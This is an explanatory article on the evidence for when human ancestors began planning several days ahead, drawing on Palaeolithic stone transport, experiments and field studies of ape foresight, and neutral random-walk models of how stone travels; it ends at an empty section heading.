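# When human ancestors began to plan over several days: the archaeological evidence and its explanations

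## What multi-day planning is and what trace it could leave

Multi-day planning is acting now for a goal at least one night away, and choosing the steps in between to serve that goal. People often do this, for example when they sow, save or pack for a journey. Other animals do it far less or not at all, so hominins (members of the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos) must have become good at it at some point. Archaeologists disagree widely about when. Finestone, Plummer and colleagues (2025), in *Selective use of distant stone resources by the earliest Oldowan toolmakers*, suggest that toolmakers who carried stones in Kenya at least 2.6 million years ago (Ma) may have anticipated future needs. The American archaeologist Lewis Binford thought in the 1980s that even Neanderthals, who lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40 thousand years ago (ka), had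 little need to plan beyond a day or two.

Part of that gap exists because the evidence is mostly broken stone, which reflects actions rather than intentions. The word "planning" also contributes, because it covers several abilities that do not always occur together.

### The terms

Salt cod is hardly edible until it has soaked for a day or two in several changes of water. A man who puts a piece in to soak on Wednesday evening, after a large meal, for a supper on Friday is planning over several days. *Planning depth* is the time, and the number of dependent steps, between a preparatory act and the use it prepares for. In this example it is two days and perhaps four steps, each useless without the one before. Time and the number of steps can vary independently. A stew may wait in the freezer for a month after a single step, while a soufflé takes a dozen dependent steps within an hour.

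*Episodic foresight* is imagining a particular future situation, including needs one does not feel now. The man uses it if he is full but pictures his guests arriving hungry on Friday. He could also prepare the meal without it, by reading the packet and counting back from Friday. His brother may picture the supper in every detail and never buy the fish. *Goal persistence* is continuing to pursue a goal through delays, interruptions and competing wants. The man shows it on Thursday when he gets home late, somebody offers him pizza, and he changes the water anyway. Someone who tugs at the same jammed window every day for a week is also persistent, but has prepared nothing.

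Of these, planning depth is the one an archaeologist might be able to estimate from objects. Foresight would leave the same traces in the bowl as counting back from Friday.

Published definitions of planning often set no minimum length of time. Finestone and colleagues define forward planning as the ability to make decisions about future events that will happen in other places. A ten-kilometre walk to fetch stone for cutting up a carcass would qualify, though it can be done in an afternoon. Gulz distinguishes immediate planning, which serves a present need, from anticipatory planning, which serves a future one. This distinction doesn't specify a number of days either.

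### What can pass for a plan

A squirrel in its first autumn buries nuts that it will eat in January, although it has never seen a winter. The delay is longer than in most human plans, and burying the nuts is useful only if the squirrel eats them later. But this behaviour evolved by natural selection over many generations, so the squirrel can do it without any idea that winter is coming.

One way to tell an inherited routine from a plan is to interrupt the behaviour. Wenban-Smith, in *Behaviour and cognition in the Lower and Middle Palaeolithic*, gives the case of a funnel-web spider in a glass, which keeps building its web by instinct and starves. A commuter whose car has run out of petrol does not keep pressing the accelerator. Habit is harder to distinguish from planning than instinct is, because the commuter drives to work almost automatically but can still think when the routine breaks.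 If the man with the cod soaks it every Wednesday because his mother did, the plan may have been hers, and an uneventful week would not show whether he could make his own.

Chains of short decisions cause archaeologists the most trouble. Suppose the man puts the fish in water on Wednesday only to rinse it, leaves it there because the phone rings, and changes the water on Thursday because it smells. On Friday he finds that the fish is ready for supper. He was responding each time to something in front of him, but the bowl looks exactly as it would have if he had planned.

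We can't interrupt a toolmaker who died 200,000 years ago, so the closest test is whether the same people worked differently when their circumstances differed. Roebroeks (1988), in *The Belvédère 'data'*, compared scatters of flint that lay within about five hectares at Maastricht-Belvédère, a quarry in the Netherlands. He attributed them to one population that had the same stone available throughout. At one spot the knappers had prepared their cores with great care, while at another they had worked unprepared cores wastefully. A fixed routine is unlikely to produce that difference, but the difference doesn't show that the knappers planned over days. Roebroeks attributes it partly to activities they anticipated and partly to their immediate needs.

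### Hominins and stone industries, 3.3 Ma to 40 ka

Archaeologists divide this stretch of time by "industries", ways of working stone that recur from site to site.

| Date | Hominins | Stone industry |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 Ma | Maker unknown; *Australopithecus* and its relatives were alive | First known stone tools, at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya |
| At least 2.6 Ma | Early *Homo*; *Paranthropus*, a heavy-jawed side branch | Oldowan: simple cores and flakes |
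| About 1.8 Ma | *Homo erectus* | Acheulean: handaxes and cleavers, for more than 1.5 million years |
| By about 430 ka | Early Neanderthals in Europe | Acheulean continues |
| About 300 ka | *Homo sapiens* in Africa, Neanderthals in Europe | Middle Stone Age in Africa, Middle Palaeolithic in Europe: prepared cores, flake tools and points |
| About 40 ka | Last Neanderthals | Middle Palaeolithic ends in Europe |

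The dates and makers of these tools are less clear-cut than they look in a table. At Nyayanga, a Kenyan site described by Finestone and colleagues, Oldowan tools lay with remains of *Paranthropus*, so archaeologists cannot assume that a direct human ancestor made early tools. Will, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *Specialised and persistent raw material procurement by humans in the Middle Pleistocene*, date the Middle Stone Age to about 300 to 30 ka. For Europe, Gamble and Roebroeks (1999), in *The Middle Palaeolithic*, gave the same span, while *The Mousterian in North-Western Tuscany* uses calibrated dates and puts the end of the period nearer 40 ka.

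Gamble and Roebroeks also complain about how their colleagues use such schemes. They argue that if researchers study the middle period only to rank it above the earlier one and below the later one, the only lesson they will draw is that progress was inevitable. Researchers need to establish separately whether people who made flakes in a new way also planned further ahead.

### How "planning depth" entered archaeology

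In the 1960s Binford and Sally Binford explained the variety of Neanderthal toolkits as equipment for different activities. Wenban-Smith points out that they assumed Neanderthals' capacities were much like our own, the opposite of the position Binford later became known for. Binford then studied living hunters, including the Nunamiut of Alaska. In 1980 he described two extremes of hunter-gatherer life, summarized in Dusseldorp's *A view to a kill* (2009). Foragers move the whole camp to the food, gather what they need day by day and seldom store any. Collectors leave the camp where it is, send small parties on expeditions and store what they bring back. Collecting seems to require more planning, and Binford found that it became more important as the climate got colder.

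By comparison, he saw little evidence of planning at the Neanderthal sites. He found no stored food and no "curated" tools, meaning tools that their owners carry about, repair and keep for later instead of making them on the spot and discarding them after use. In 1982 he wrote that Middle Palaeolithic tactics "do not require much planning ahead (that is, beyond one or two days)". Five years later he contrasted a "cultural geography", with long-term planning and organised movement, with a "niche geography", in which hominins responded to whatever situation they met. His 1982 estimate is not as low as its reputation suggests, because planning two days ahead already counts as multi-day planning.

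In *Planning depth, anticipation and the organization of middle palaeolithic technology*, Roebroeks, Kolen and Rensink (1988) adopted Binford's term but disputed his conclusion. Their interest began with refitting, which means fitting struck pieces back together to recover the order of the blows. At Belvédère, pieces were missing or had arrived ready-made, so the inhabitants must have carried cores and finished flakes in and out. Reports on other sites showed the same pattern in many places. In south-western France, according to figures they cite from the archaeologist Jean-Michel Geneste, 65 to 98% of the stone at a site came from within about 5 km, and its users made only about 5% of it into tools. Stone from 50 to 80 km away was rare and arrived only as products of the last stages of work, and 75 to 100% of it had been used. Handaxes also had a form that suits repeated resharpening. Roebroeks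 and colleagues inferred considerable planning depth from journeys of this length with repairs on the way, and they saw no good argument from flint for a great difference between Neanderthals and the modern humans who followed.

This refutes the claim that Neanderthals had no curated tools, but it is much weaker evidence of how many days ahead they planned. Stone from farther away being scarcer and more worn down is a pattern called distance decay, and Finestone and colleagues note that it also arises when short, undirected moves add up without any planning. Similarly, toolmakers may resharpen a tool because its edge has just gone blunt.

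Roebroeks and colleagues also argued from climate. Regions with short growing seasons and scattered food seem to require anyone living there to think further ahead. Dusseldorp observes that Binford's own link between cold and collecting supports this argument, but also suspects that Neanderthals camped where several habitats met, partly to avoid expeditions. Binford's related view, that Neanderthals mostly scavenged their larger animals, is no longer accepted. Later researchers found faulty statistics behind his reading of Grotte Vaufrey, a key French cave, and Dusseldorp concludes that Neanderthals got their meat mainly by hunting.

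In *Periodisations and double standards in the study of the Palaeolithic*, Roebroeks and Corbey (2000) argue that researchers treat the same phenomenon differently depending on whether they attribute it to "archaic" or "modern" humans. Whether imported flint is taken as evidence of planning or explained by a series of short-term decisions, the same reasoning should apply at Neanderthal and modern human sites.

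The term "planning depth" is still used, but its meaning has drifted. *Is early silcrete heat treatment a new behavioural proxy* credits people in southern Africa, possibly as early as 165 ka, with high planning depth because they could foresee what fire would do to stone. Here depth refers more to steps and foreseen effects than to days. According to *Butchering knives and hafting at the Late Middle Paleolithic open-air site*, archaeologists of the Levant judge planning depth by whether people equipped individuals with ready tools for whatever came up on the move, or stocked places instead.

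### Collecting stone in passing or on purpose

Much of the argument depends on how people obtained stone. Drawing on studies of recent hunter-gatherers, Will and colleagues distinguish two ways. In *embedded procurement*, people pick up stone during a trip made for another purpose, such as a hunt, which saves time and energy. In *direct procurement*, a party sets out specifically to get a certain stone from a certain place. Most archaeologists have treated embedded procurement as the rule for the whole Palaeolithic, even for stone carried more than 50 km.

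Direct procurement is harder to demonstrate than embedded procurement. An excavator has to rule out that people collected the stone on a trip made for another purpose, which requires an undisturbed, well-dated site next to the source with no sign of hunting or camping. Caves where people lived are usually far from the source and contain the mixed remains of many visits. Archaeologists therefore attribute many cases to embedded procurement by default.

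Whether people made a special trip for stone or collected it in passing doesn't show how far ahead they were planning. A group can leave for an outcrop after breakfast and be using the stone by noon. A hunter who delays making new spear points because next week's route passes good flint will collect it in passing, but has planned several days ahead.

### Three questions for any find

Given all this, a find counts as evidence of multi-day planning only to the extent that it survives these questions:

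1. How long did the activity take, from the first preparatory act to the use?
2. Do the early steps make sense without the later goal?
3. Would a simpler process leave the same trace?

Dating methods cannot show how many days an activity took. At Jojosi in South Africa, luminescence dating, which measures how long ago sediment was last exposed to light, places the oldest stone-working layer between 258,000 and 201,000 years ago. Estimates in days have to come from the tasks themselves, for example from how fast people walk or how long meat takes to dry.

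Some of the flint at Grotte Vaufrey, in a layer more than about 120,000 years old, comes from sources 80 km from the cave. That is more than a comfortable day's walk, so at least one night probably passed between picking up the stone and dropping it. But people could have brought it in a series of short moves, carrying it each day only for that day's work. At Jojosi, Will and colleagues found that people knocked the outer surface off blocks of hornfels, a fine-grained rock, prepared cores and took the best pieces away. Of 40 blanks examined for wear, one had possible traces of use. Preparing the stone this way makes little sense unless people meant to use it later, somewhere else. But nobody yet knows where the pieces went, and people could have used them that same evening.

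### Latest possible dates and missing materials

The oldest known trace of an ability shows that hominins had it by that date, but they may have had it earlier. For us to find a trace, someone must have used the ability in a way that left something durable, the ground must have preserved it, and somebody must dig in the right spot. Finds at a single site, Nyayanga, added over half a million years to the known history of carrying stone more than about 3 km, and Finestone and colleagues stress how few sites older than 2 Ma are known. Wenban-Smith similarly argues that tools that did not require an advanced ability don't prove that their makers lacked it. This reasoning sets no limit on how early planning could have begun, so that limit has to come from other evidence, chiefly experiments with living apes.

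The gaps follow a pattern, because wood, hide and plants rot, and people would have used them for many of the things most plainly meant for later use, such as dried food, cord, clothing and bags. Hussain and Will (2020) remark in *Materiality, Agency and Evolution of Lithic Technology* that research on the Palaeolithic relies heavily, and often exclusively, on stone. *It's in the bag* dates the first signs of manufactured containers to around 50 ka, based on a fragment of cord and a couple of vessels made of wood and stalagmite. It also argues that hominins probably relied on containers much earlier, perhaps from the time when small tools became common.

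*Veiled agency?* suggests getting around this loss by looking for durable traces of behaviour that would have been impossible or absurdly laborious without the missing object. A long sea crossing implies a water container. Bringing roots back to a camp from a distance probably implies a bag, since a handful would not be worth the walk. The method is sensible, but the second inference depends on independent evidence that hominins brought roots back to camp, and that evidence is disputed.

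Fine sediment beside rivers and lakes preserves sites best. Roebroeks worried that archaeologists know mainly how these people lived near water (the "wet feet" part) and in some caves, and little about the higher ground where longer stays were more practical.

Because remains rot and are buried unevenly, hominins may have planned ahead more than the evidence suggests. But when remains from different visits are mixed together, the evidence can exaggerate their planning. Archaeologists infer that toolmakers selected their stone when a good material is more common at a site than in the surrounding area, and they often treat such selection as a reason to suspect planning. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* cautions that a single layer may combine remains from many occasions, which complicates this inference. Roebroeks thought it very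 likely that many rich Middle Palaeolithic sites in Europe were several sparse sites on top of each other, which built up too quickly for sediment to separate them.

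## What living great apes show about planning for the next day

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans, and orangutans are the most distantly related of the great apes. An ability that all of them share probably goes back to their last common ancestor, about 14 million years ago, so the first hominins probably had it too. This inference isn't certain, because two lineages can evolve the same ability separately, but it is the best available way to estimate what hominins could do before they left any tools.

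### Tools kept overnight

Much of the later research responds to an experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call at a Max Planck institute in Leipzig, published as *Apes save tools for future use* (2006). They first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to get fruit out of an apparatus with a tool. In the test, the ape found the apparatus baited but blocked, with suitable and unsuitable tools in the room. After five minutes the experimenters sent the ape to a waiting room and removed any tools it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in and unblocked the apparatus. The ape therefore had to choose the right tool, carry it out and bring it back, as Bräuer and Call (2015) explain in *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*.

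Some apes were much better at this than others. The orangutan Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, according to Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead*. Science News' *Mental Leap* reports an average of 7 of 16 and a low of 2, while Live Science's *In the Tool Shed, Apes Plan Ahead* gives a lower overall success rate of about 30%. Two of the eight tools were suitable, so an ape choosing one at random would have been right a quarter of the time, but it would still have had to bring the tool back to succeed.

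Mulcahy and Call then extended the delay to 14 hours for Dokana and a bonobo, Kuno. Kuno returned with the right tool in 8 of 12 trials, better than he had done after an hour, and Dokana did so in 7 of 11. If they took the tool to use it in the morning, this is a minimal form of multi-day planning, spanning one night and involving very few steps. But only two animals did it, and the experimenters had picked them because they did well on the shorter test.

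Mathias and Helena Osvath of Lund University reported a related experiment in 2008. Live Science's *Like Humans, Other Apes Plan Ahead* says the subjects were two female chimpanzees and a male orangutan at Furuvik Zoo in Sweden, and the tool was a hose. The apes could take either a favourite food to eat at once or the hose, which would get them a larger reward about an hour later. Osvath and Persson (2013), in *Great apes can defer exchange*, report that both species could pass up the food and take the tool. The experiment therefore also tested self-control, which Mulcahy and Call's had not, since their apes gave up nothing by picking up a tool.

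### Objects that only a person will accept

In *Chimpanzees fail to plan in an exchange task* (2008), Dufour and Sterck trained chimpanzees to exchange an object for food, then required them to collect the object an hour in advance. Every chimpanzee failed, although three of them planned successfully when the task needed a tool. Dufour and Sterck suggested that chimpanzees can plan only where the outcome depends on their own behaviour alone. An ape can use a tool whenever it has the apparatus in front of it, but a token is worthless unless somebody is willing to trade for it. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis, both prominent sceptics, cited the failure as evidence that apes have surprisingly poor foresight.

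Osvath and Persson repeated the exchange with two chimpanzees and two orangutans, all of which had traded objects with zookeepers before. They taught each ape that it could trade a bent metal strip for about a fifth of a banana, but would get nothing for a rope, a cloth or a wooden rod. The ape could take only one object from a tray in one version, and as many as it liked from a room in the other. Fifteen minutes after the choice, a different person asked for the strip at another place. The table shows the number of trials in which an ape chose the strip, kept it and handed it over.

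| Ape | One object from a tray | Free choice in a room |
|---|---|---|
| Manda, chimpanzee | 9 of 13 | 6 of 12 |
| Maria-Magdalena, chimpanzee | Did not take part | 7 of 12 |
| Naong, orangutan | 11 of 13 | 7 of 12, though he entered the room only 8 times |
| Dunja, orangutan | 0 of 14 | 0; she refused to enter |

Dunja's score of zero is misleading, because she picked the strip from the tray 11 times but then went to sit with Naong, who took it from her. Osvath and Persson suggest that she may have valued his company more than a fifth of a banana.

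These results show that chimpanzees and orangutans can make deferred exchanges, so the earlier failure can't support a general claim about poor foresight. They are weaker evidence of planning because, as Osvath and Persson concede, the apes may have picked the strip merely because it had so often brought them food, and handed it over later because someone asked for it and they remembered having it.

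### The spoon test

In an Estonian folktale, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the dessert because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. The psychologist Endel Tulving based the *spoon test* on this story. An animal passes if it obtains something it doesn't yet need and can't use where it is, because it will need it later somewhere else.

The test is designed to check the *Bischof-Köhler hypothesis* that animals other than humans cannot set aside their present state to consider what they will want in the future. The man who soaked his cod after a large meal did this, because he was preparing for hunger he did not yet feel. A hungry chimpanzee that walks to a fruit tree is acting on its present hunger, however far away the tree is.

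Apes that save tools meet part of this standard. Mulcahy and Call found that apes could succeed even when they couldn't see the apparatus while choosing a tool. But an ape that takes a tool in the evening may already want the grapes it can get with it. In case hunger explained the choice, the experimenters also ran a version with juice as the reward, but an ape can already want juice too.

A male chimpanzee who threw stones at zoo visitors may come closer to planning for the next day. Osvath and Karvonen (2012), in *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee*, report that he prepared for visitors before they arrived by breaking pieces of cement off his enclosure, piling them up and hiding them under hay. He was presumably not yet angry when he did this. However, he is only one animal, he was not tested under controlled conditions, and he prepared hours ahead at most.

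The clearest challenge to the hypothesis comes from birds. In an experiment that Bräuer and Call summarize, scrub-jays spent alternate mornings in a compartment with food and one without. When the birds could store food the evening before, they put most of it in the compartment without food. New Caledonian crows have also passed a version of the spoon test. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020), the researchers showed crows a baited apparatus, offered them five objects five minutes later and gave them access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. Birds and apes are so distantly related that they probably evolved these abilities separately. This weakens the inference that species sharing an ability inherited it from a common ancestor, though less so for chimpanzees and orangutans, which are much more closely related to each other.

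The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis also doesn't help much in identifying planning over several days. Testing it requires a change in what the animal wants, but no minimum delay. A jay could refute it by storing food ten minutes before getting hungry. A man who spends two days preparing a supper would not refute it if he is already hungry when he starts. People don't always meet this standard either. Thom and Clayton (2015) point out in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking* that hungry shoppers systematically buy too much.

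### Could the apes simply have learned to like the tool?

According to the associative-learning objection, an ape can keep a tool overnight without thinking about the next day. During training, the ape uses a certain pipe and gets grapes. After enough repetitions the pipe itself becomes attractive, much as a dog gets excited about its lead. The ape then picks up the pipe in the evening, keeps it overnight and takes it along when the door opens in the morning, all because it likes having it. The same kind of chain of short decisions could also explain a transported stone.

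When the first results came out, Daniel Povinelli, who studied ape cognition at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, told Science News that the apes had no experience with the unsuitable tools, which "might as well be books of Shakespeare". He added that most of the apes did not bring the pipe back consistently until halfway through the experiment, as one would expect if they were learning an association. Suddendorf was more impressed and called the result the most extensive foresight yet seen in a nonhuman primate, but he thought much more experimentation was needed to establish what apes foresee.

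Mulcahy and Call had anticipated the objection. They gave apes new to the task the same tools but no apparatus, and rewarded them if they brought the right tool back. Most did not, so a reward for carrying the tool wasn't enough to produce the behaviour. The Osvaths tested whether an ape that already had a suitable tool would value a second one. It did not, although a second tool should be as attractive as the first if the animal just likes such objects. Osvath and Persson add that Dufour and Sterck's chimpanzees failed to collect a token that had earned them food many times. If past rewards alone made apes save things, those chimpanzees should have collected the token.

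These replies make the simplest version of the objection unlikely. A subtler version is that apes choose a tool because they understand what it does, without expecting to use it at any particular time. Bräuer and Call tried to rule this out by giving 25 apes wooden boards instead of tools. The boards were useless until the apes split them into sticks. Each stick could push one grape out of a tube, and the ape could not get the stick back afterwards. The apes had eight minutes to make sticks while the tubes were blocked, and then either 120 or 50 seconds to use them. They needed eight sticks in some trials and one or none in others.

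The apes made sticks in advance mainly when they needed them, as planners would. But when they needed eight, they prepared fewer than two on average. *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* summarizes the argument of the critics Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley, who take this as a sign that apes are insensitive to the specific situation ahead. The apes did not prepare more when they had only 50 seconds, although even the most skilful needed five to ten seconds per stick, or 40 to 80 seconds for eight. This weakens the objection that they could make sticks too quickly to have much reason to prepare. The grapes were also in place throughout the eight minutes, so the task provides little evidence about planning for goals that are out of sight.

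Mulcahy (2018), in *An Orangutan Hangs Up a Tool for Future Use*, noticed another weakness in the tool-saving experiments. The apes never secured their tools or hid them from rivals, and often lost them. A person who knew he needed a key in the morning would probably put it somewhere safe. Mulcahy did see such care in Riau, an orangutan at Singapore Zoo, who raked in fruit with a heavy stick and began wedging it into the fence between turns. Riau hung the stick up in 59 of the 60 trials in which more fruit was coming, but in only one of the 12 in which he had seen that the container was empty. He never hung up a lighter stick, which he could hold without much effort. A general liking for the tool would not easily explain this pattern, but Riau only had to wait for a minute.

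### Figs for breakfast

Field studies avoid part of this problem because wild apes aren't trained with grapes. Karline Janmaat and her colleagues followed five female chimpanzees in Taï National Park in Ivory Coast for a total of 275 days, in three periods when food was scarce. *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) explains the reasoning behind the study: more animal species eat figs than the fruit of any other plant genus, so a ripe fig tree doesn't stay full for long. A chimpanzee that sleeps far from one has to leave early or risk finding the fruit gone. It has less need to hurry if its breakfast is a fruit that lasts longer.

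Female chimpanzees left their nests earlier for figs when the tree was far away. Some of these journeys began in the dark, when predators were active, according to UC Davis, where one of the co-authors worked. The chimpanzees also built their nests more in the direction of the next day's breakfast when it was a short-lived fruit, according to the Max Planck Society's *The early chimp gets the fig*. The researchers controlled for weather, which might also have affected when the animals got up. The earlier departures for distant figs are the strongest evidence of planning here, because a chimpanzee that woke early out of hunger would leave early for any fruit.

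The position of the nests is easier to explain without assuming a plan. A chimpanzee that wants figs in the late afternoon may set off towards them, run out of daylight and sleep where it is. Its nest would then lie on the way to the figs it eats the next morning, even though it had set out to eat them that evening.

Thom and Clayton raise two other doubts. First, the chimpanzees were adults and may have learned by trial and error, in the years before the study, that leaving early helps them get distant figs. The researchers' precautions against learning during the 275 days of the study could not rule this out. Second, a chimpanzee planning a route to breakfast is probably motivated by a present desire for food, in which case even excellent route planning would not refute the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

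The second doubt is less serious for the question of when planning over days began, because a goal can be a day away whether or not the animal already wants it. Thom and Clayton also consider the hypothesis too narrow, and would count truly flexible route planning as strong evidence for a type of thinking about the future. The doubt about learning matters more, because a learned rule about figs would not help the animal plan anything else. They suggest asking whether a briefly delayed chimpanzee would change course for a tree less likely to be empty by then.

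### Orangutans that announce their route

Adult male orangutans in Sumatra develop large cheek pads, known as flanges, and give long calls that carry over a kilometre. A call lasts about 80 seconds on average, and the male faces the same way throughout. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* (van Schaik, Damerius and Isler, 2013) tested whether that direction predicts where he goes next, using 1,169 calls by 15 males in the swamp forest of Suaq Balimbing. For each call, the researchers took the male's position at half-hour intervals afterwards and measured the angle between the direction he had faced and the direction from the calling place to each position. An angle of 0° means that his new position lay exactly in the direction he had faced. If calls and travel were unrelated, the angles would average 90°.

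After a male's first spontaneous call of the day, the median angle was 45° an hour later and 59° after five hours, and it stayed significantly below 90° for eight hours. The more important result is that 41 calls males gave in the evening, just before nesting or from the nest, predicted their travel until four the next afternoon, about 22 hours later, with median angles of roughly 50 to 70°. The prediction held even when the male did not call again early in the morning.

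In 18 cases the direction of a male's evening call differed by more than 45° from that of his last hour of travel, so he was not just calling in the direction he was already going. On the following mornings these males wandered, probably to feed, but by midday they were moving roughly in the direction they had called. They did this without returning to the place where they had called, so nothing there could have prompted them. Females also seem to have used the information in the calls. In 13 cases where a female had heard an evening call, she tended to set off towards it in the morning, and on average she was no farther from the male at ten o'clock than she had been overnight.

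The evening calls predict the next day's direction better than chance, but only loosely, with an error of 50°. The dominant male made 30 of the 41 calls, so the evidence comes largely from one orangutan. It is also unclear whether a male keeps his goal overnight or forms it again in the morning. A male who remembers a good fruiting area to the north could face it when he calls because he finds it attractive, then decide to go there when he wakes up for the same reason. Van Schaik and colleagues argue that he keeps to a direction he set himself, since his targets change from day to day and he returns to his course after detours. That is plausible, but the angles alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

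### Tools for a particular termite nest

Wild chimpanzees also prepare tools before they reach the place where they will use them, including hammer stones for nuts and termite tools in the Congo Basin. In the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, chimpanzees fish for termites with plant stems whose ends they have frayed into a brush. At underground nests they must first make a tunnel with a stout stick. Cameras at the nests recorded the origin of 239 fishing stems, and chimpanzees arrived with 190 of them. The stout sticks last for weeks or months, and chimpanzees usually used one already lying at the nest.

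The chimpanzees carried both tools together seven times, always to underground nests, and never brought a heavy stick to a nest above ground. This suggests that they had a particular type of nest in mind and prepared for two steps, the second dependent on the first. The researchers, led by Stephanie Musgrave, classify the behaviour as planning for a current need such as hunger. Their cameras covered only the area around the nest, so they often could not tell how far a chimpanzee had carried a tool, or whether it had seen the nest before making the tool. The observations are therefore better evidence of how many steps the chimpanzees planned than of how far ahead they planned.

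### One night, but not several

The longest delay in any of these studies is the roughly 22 hours between an orangutan's evening call and his travel the next afternoon. The longest in the experiments is 14 hours. Both delays include only one night, and none of the studies shows an ape keeping a goal over several nights. *Wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) exploit tortoises (Kinixys erosa) via percussive technology* reports that a chimpanzee once left a half-eaten tortoise in the fork of a tree in the late afternoon and came back for it the next day. But he may have put it down because he was full and remembered it when he was hungry again.

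Apes may be capable of more than this. Van Schaik and colleagues followed individual males for up to ten consecutive days, but their analysis of evening calls covers only the following day. Janmaat counted seven studies of future planning in captive chimpanzees and one in the wild. Failures in captivity can also be misleading. In *Why might animals remember?*, Boyle and Brown (2024) give the example of gibbons, which are small apes. Gibbons did badly at pulling in food with a stick that lay on the ground, and seemed not to understand the task. But their hands are poorly suited to picking things up from flat surfaces, and they did as well as other apes when the objects were at shoulder height.

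On present evidence, the earliest hominins could probably prepare for the next day in one or two steps, at least when the reward was food and the situation was familiar. A hominin who picked up a sharp flake in the evening and used it on a carcass the next morning need not have planned any better than Kuno did. To show that hominins planned better than this, archaeologists need evidence of a task that took at least two nights, or one with several dependent steps and a night between two of them.

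## How stone can travel far without a plan

A stone found several days' walk from its source could be evidence of planning over several days, but, like the flint at Grotte Vaufrey, it could also have arrived in a series of short carries. To tell the two apart, archaeologists need to know what pattern short carries would leave.

One way to test whether far-travelled stone is evidence of planning is to use a *neutral model*, which simulates what the record would look like if nobody chose or planned anything. The best-known example is Brantingham's *A Neutral Model of Stone Raw Material Procurement* (2003). Archaeologists had treated the variety of stone at a site, the distance it had come and the form in which people carried it as signs of planning depth, among other things. Brantingham left planning out of his simulation and still got patterns much like the real ones.

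### A random walk with a bag of stone

The simulation has one forager on a grid of 500 by 500 cells. There are 5,000 sources of stone, all equally good, in randomly chosen cells. The forager's bag holds 100 pieces, and it repeats the same steps over and over:

1. If its cell contains a source, it fills the bag to capacity.
2. It moves to one of the eight neighbouring cells or stays where it is, each with a probability of 1/9.
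3. It drops one piece, picked at random, if it has any.

The forager has no destination, doesn't remember where the sources are and doesn't prefer one kind of stone to another.

Suppose the forager fills its bag and finds no more stone. It drops one piece per move, so the bag is empty after 100 moves. Each move changes its east–west position by −1, 0 or +1 cells with equal probability, so the squared change averages 2/3. The same is true of its north–south position, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance from the source grows by an average of 4/3 per move. After 100 moves the squared distance averages about 133, and the square root of that is about 12 cells. The forager could be 100 cells away only if every move took it in the same direction, which practically never happens. Pop (2015), in *Simulating Lithic Raw Material Variability in Archaeological Contexts*, ran this walk a million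 times and found that the median number of moves needed to get back was 9, counting a diagonal move as one.

Distance decay follows from this. The forager starts at the source and often wanders back towards it, so it drops many pieces nearby. It can reach distant cells only late in the walk, when it has few pieces left, and there are many more distant cells to spread them over. Adding up the probabilities for all 100 moves shows that a cell 3 cells from the source receives about twice as many pieces as one 6 cells away, and about 11 times as many as one 12 cells away.

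Some pieces travel much farther when the forager can refill its bag. The forager drops pieces at random, so an old one may stay in the bag through several refills. In one of Pop's simulations, a piece ended up 69 cells from its source. The model can explain why stone gets scarcer with distance, but it doesn't specify the size of a cell or the duration of a move, so it can't show how many kilometres a particular piece travelled or how many nights that took. If each cell were a kilometre wide, 69 cells would be close to the 80 km that some flint travelled to Grotte Vaufrey.

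Brantingham concluded that archaeologists may find it hard to reject the neutral model at some sites. He suggested that remains from many periods may have become so mixed that traces of people's choices are lost, or that people may sometimes not have responded to differences between kinds of stone as archaeologists assume.

### What foragers carry and what they leave behind

Brantingham mostly analysed the contents of the forager's bag, whereas archaeologists find what people left on the ground. Pop repeated the original simulation 500 times to see whether this difference matters. The results confirmed that very simple behaviour can move stone a long way. But Brantingham's simulations stopped when the forager reached the edge of the grid or had visited 200 different sources. As a result, no cell collected more than 30 pieces, while excavators had recovered about 92,000 from Pech de l'Azé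 IV, a site in south-western France, by the end of the twentieth century.

Pop therefore kept the forager on the grid and ran three simulations of 250 million moves each, long enough for it to visit each cell about 1,000 times on average. The simulations differed in the number of sources and the size of the bag.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources on the grid | 5,000 | 500 | 500 |
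| Pieces the bag can hold | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Most common distance from source, in cells | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Median distance | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Longest distance | 69 | 46 | 73 |
| Most pieces in one cell | 1,234 | 918 | 1,009 |
| Most common number of sources represented in a cell | 34 | 3 | 5 |

The forager's bag held stone from far fewer sources than the ground did. In the 500 shorter simulations, which had as many sources as run A, the bag usually contained stone from only one or two sources, if any. In run A, a typical cell had stone from 34. Pop explains the difference with the example of a spot surrounded by four sources, each five cells away. Over many visits the forager brings stone from all four, but it rarely carries all four kinds at once, because it would have to visit every source before using up the stone from the first. A site with stone from every direction therefore doesn't show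 that anybody carried such a mixture or planned a route that took in all the sources.

Some sources also supplied far more stone than others, even though the forager had no preference among them. In run A the totals ranged from about 8,000 to about 56,000 pieces. Isolated sources tended to supply the most, because the forager usually arrived there with an emptier bag. An archaeologist who predicted the amounts from distance alone could mistake the difference for a preference.

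Pop also checked Brantingham's comparison with Grotte Vaufrey. The site's farthest stone source is only about twice as far away as the most common distance. According to Brantingham's results, about a third of the pieces should have come from at least that far. The real pattern therefore has a similar general shape to the simulated one but different proportions. This doesn't show whether people at Vaufrey planned, because the proportions also depend on the landscape. In Pop's longer simulations, the longest distance recorded in a cell was typically about nine times the most common one when sources were plentiful, but only about twice when they were scarce.

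Pop concludes that a general resemblance between a site and the model can neither prove nor disprove that people chose their stone. Chance and choice may both have contributed to the same collection. A proper test needs simulations on a map of the real sources to predict how much of each stone should be at the site and how much that amount varies by chance. Departures from these predictions would then suggest particular behaviour. If a stone is much more common on one side of its source, people probably didn't move at random. A large collection far from any source would suggest the same, since large collections formed only at or near sources in the simulations. But the sources must be surveyed very thoroughly, because missing even one can change the predictions substantially.

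### Longer journeys or longer-lasting tools

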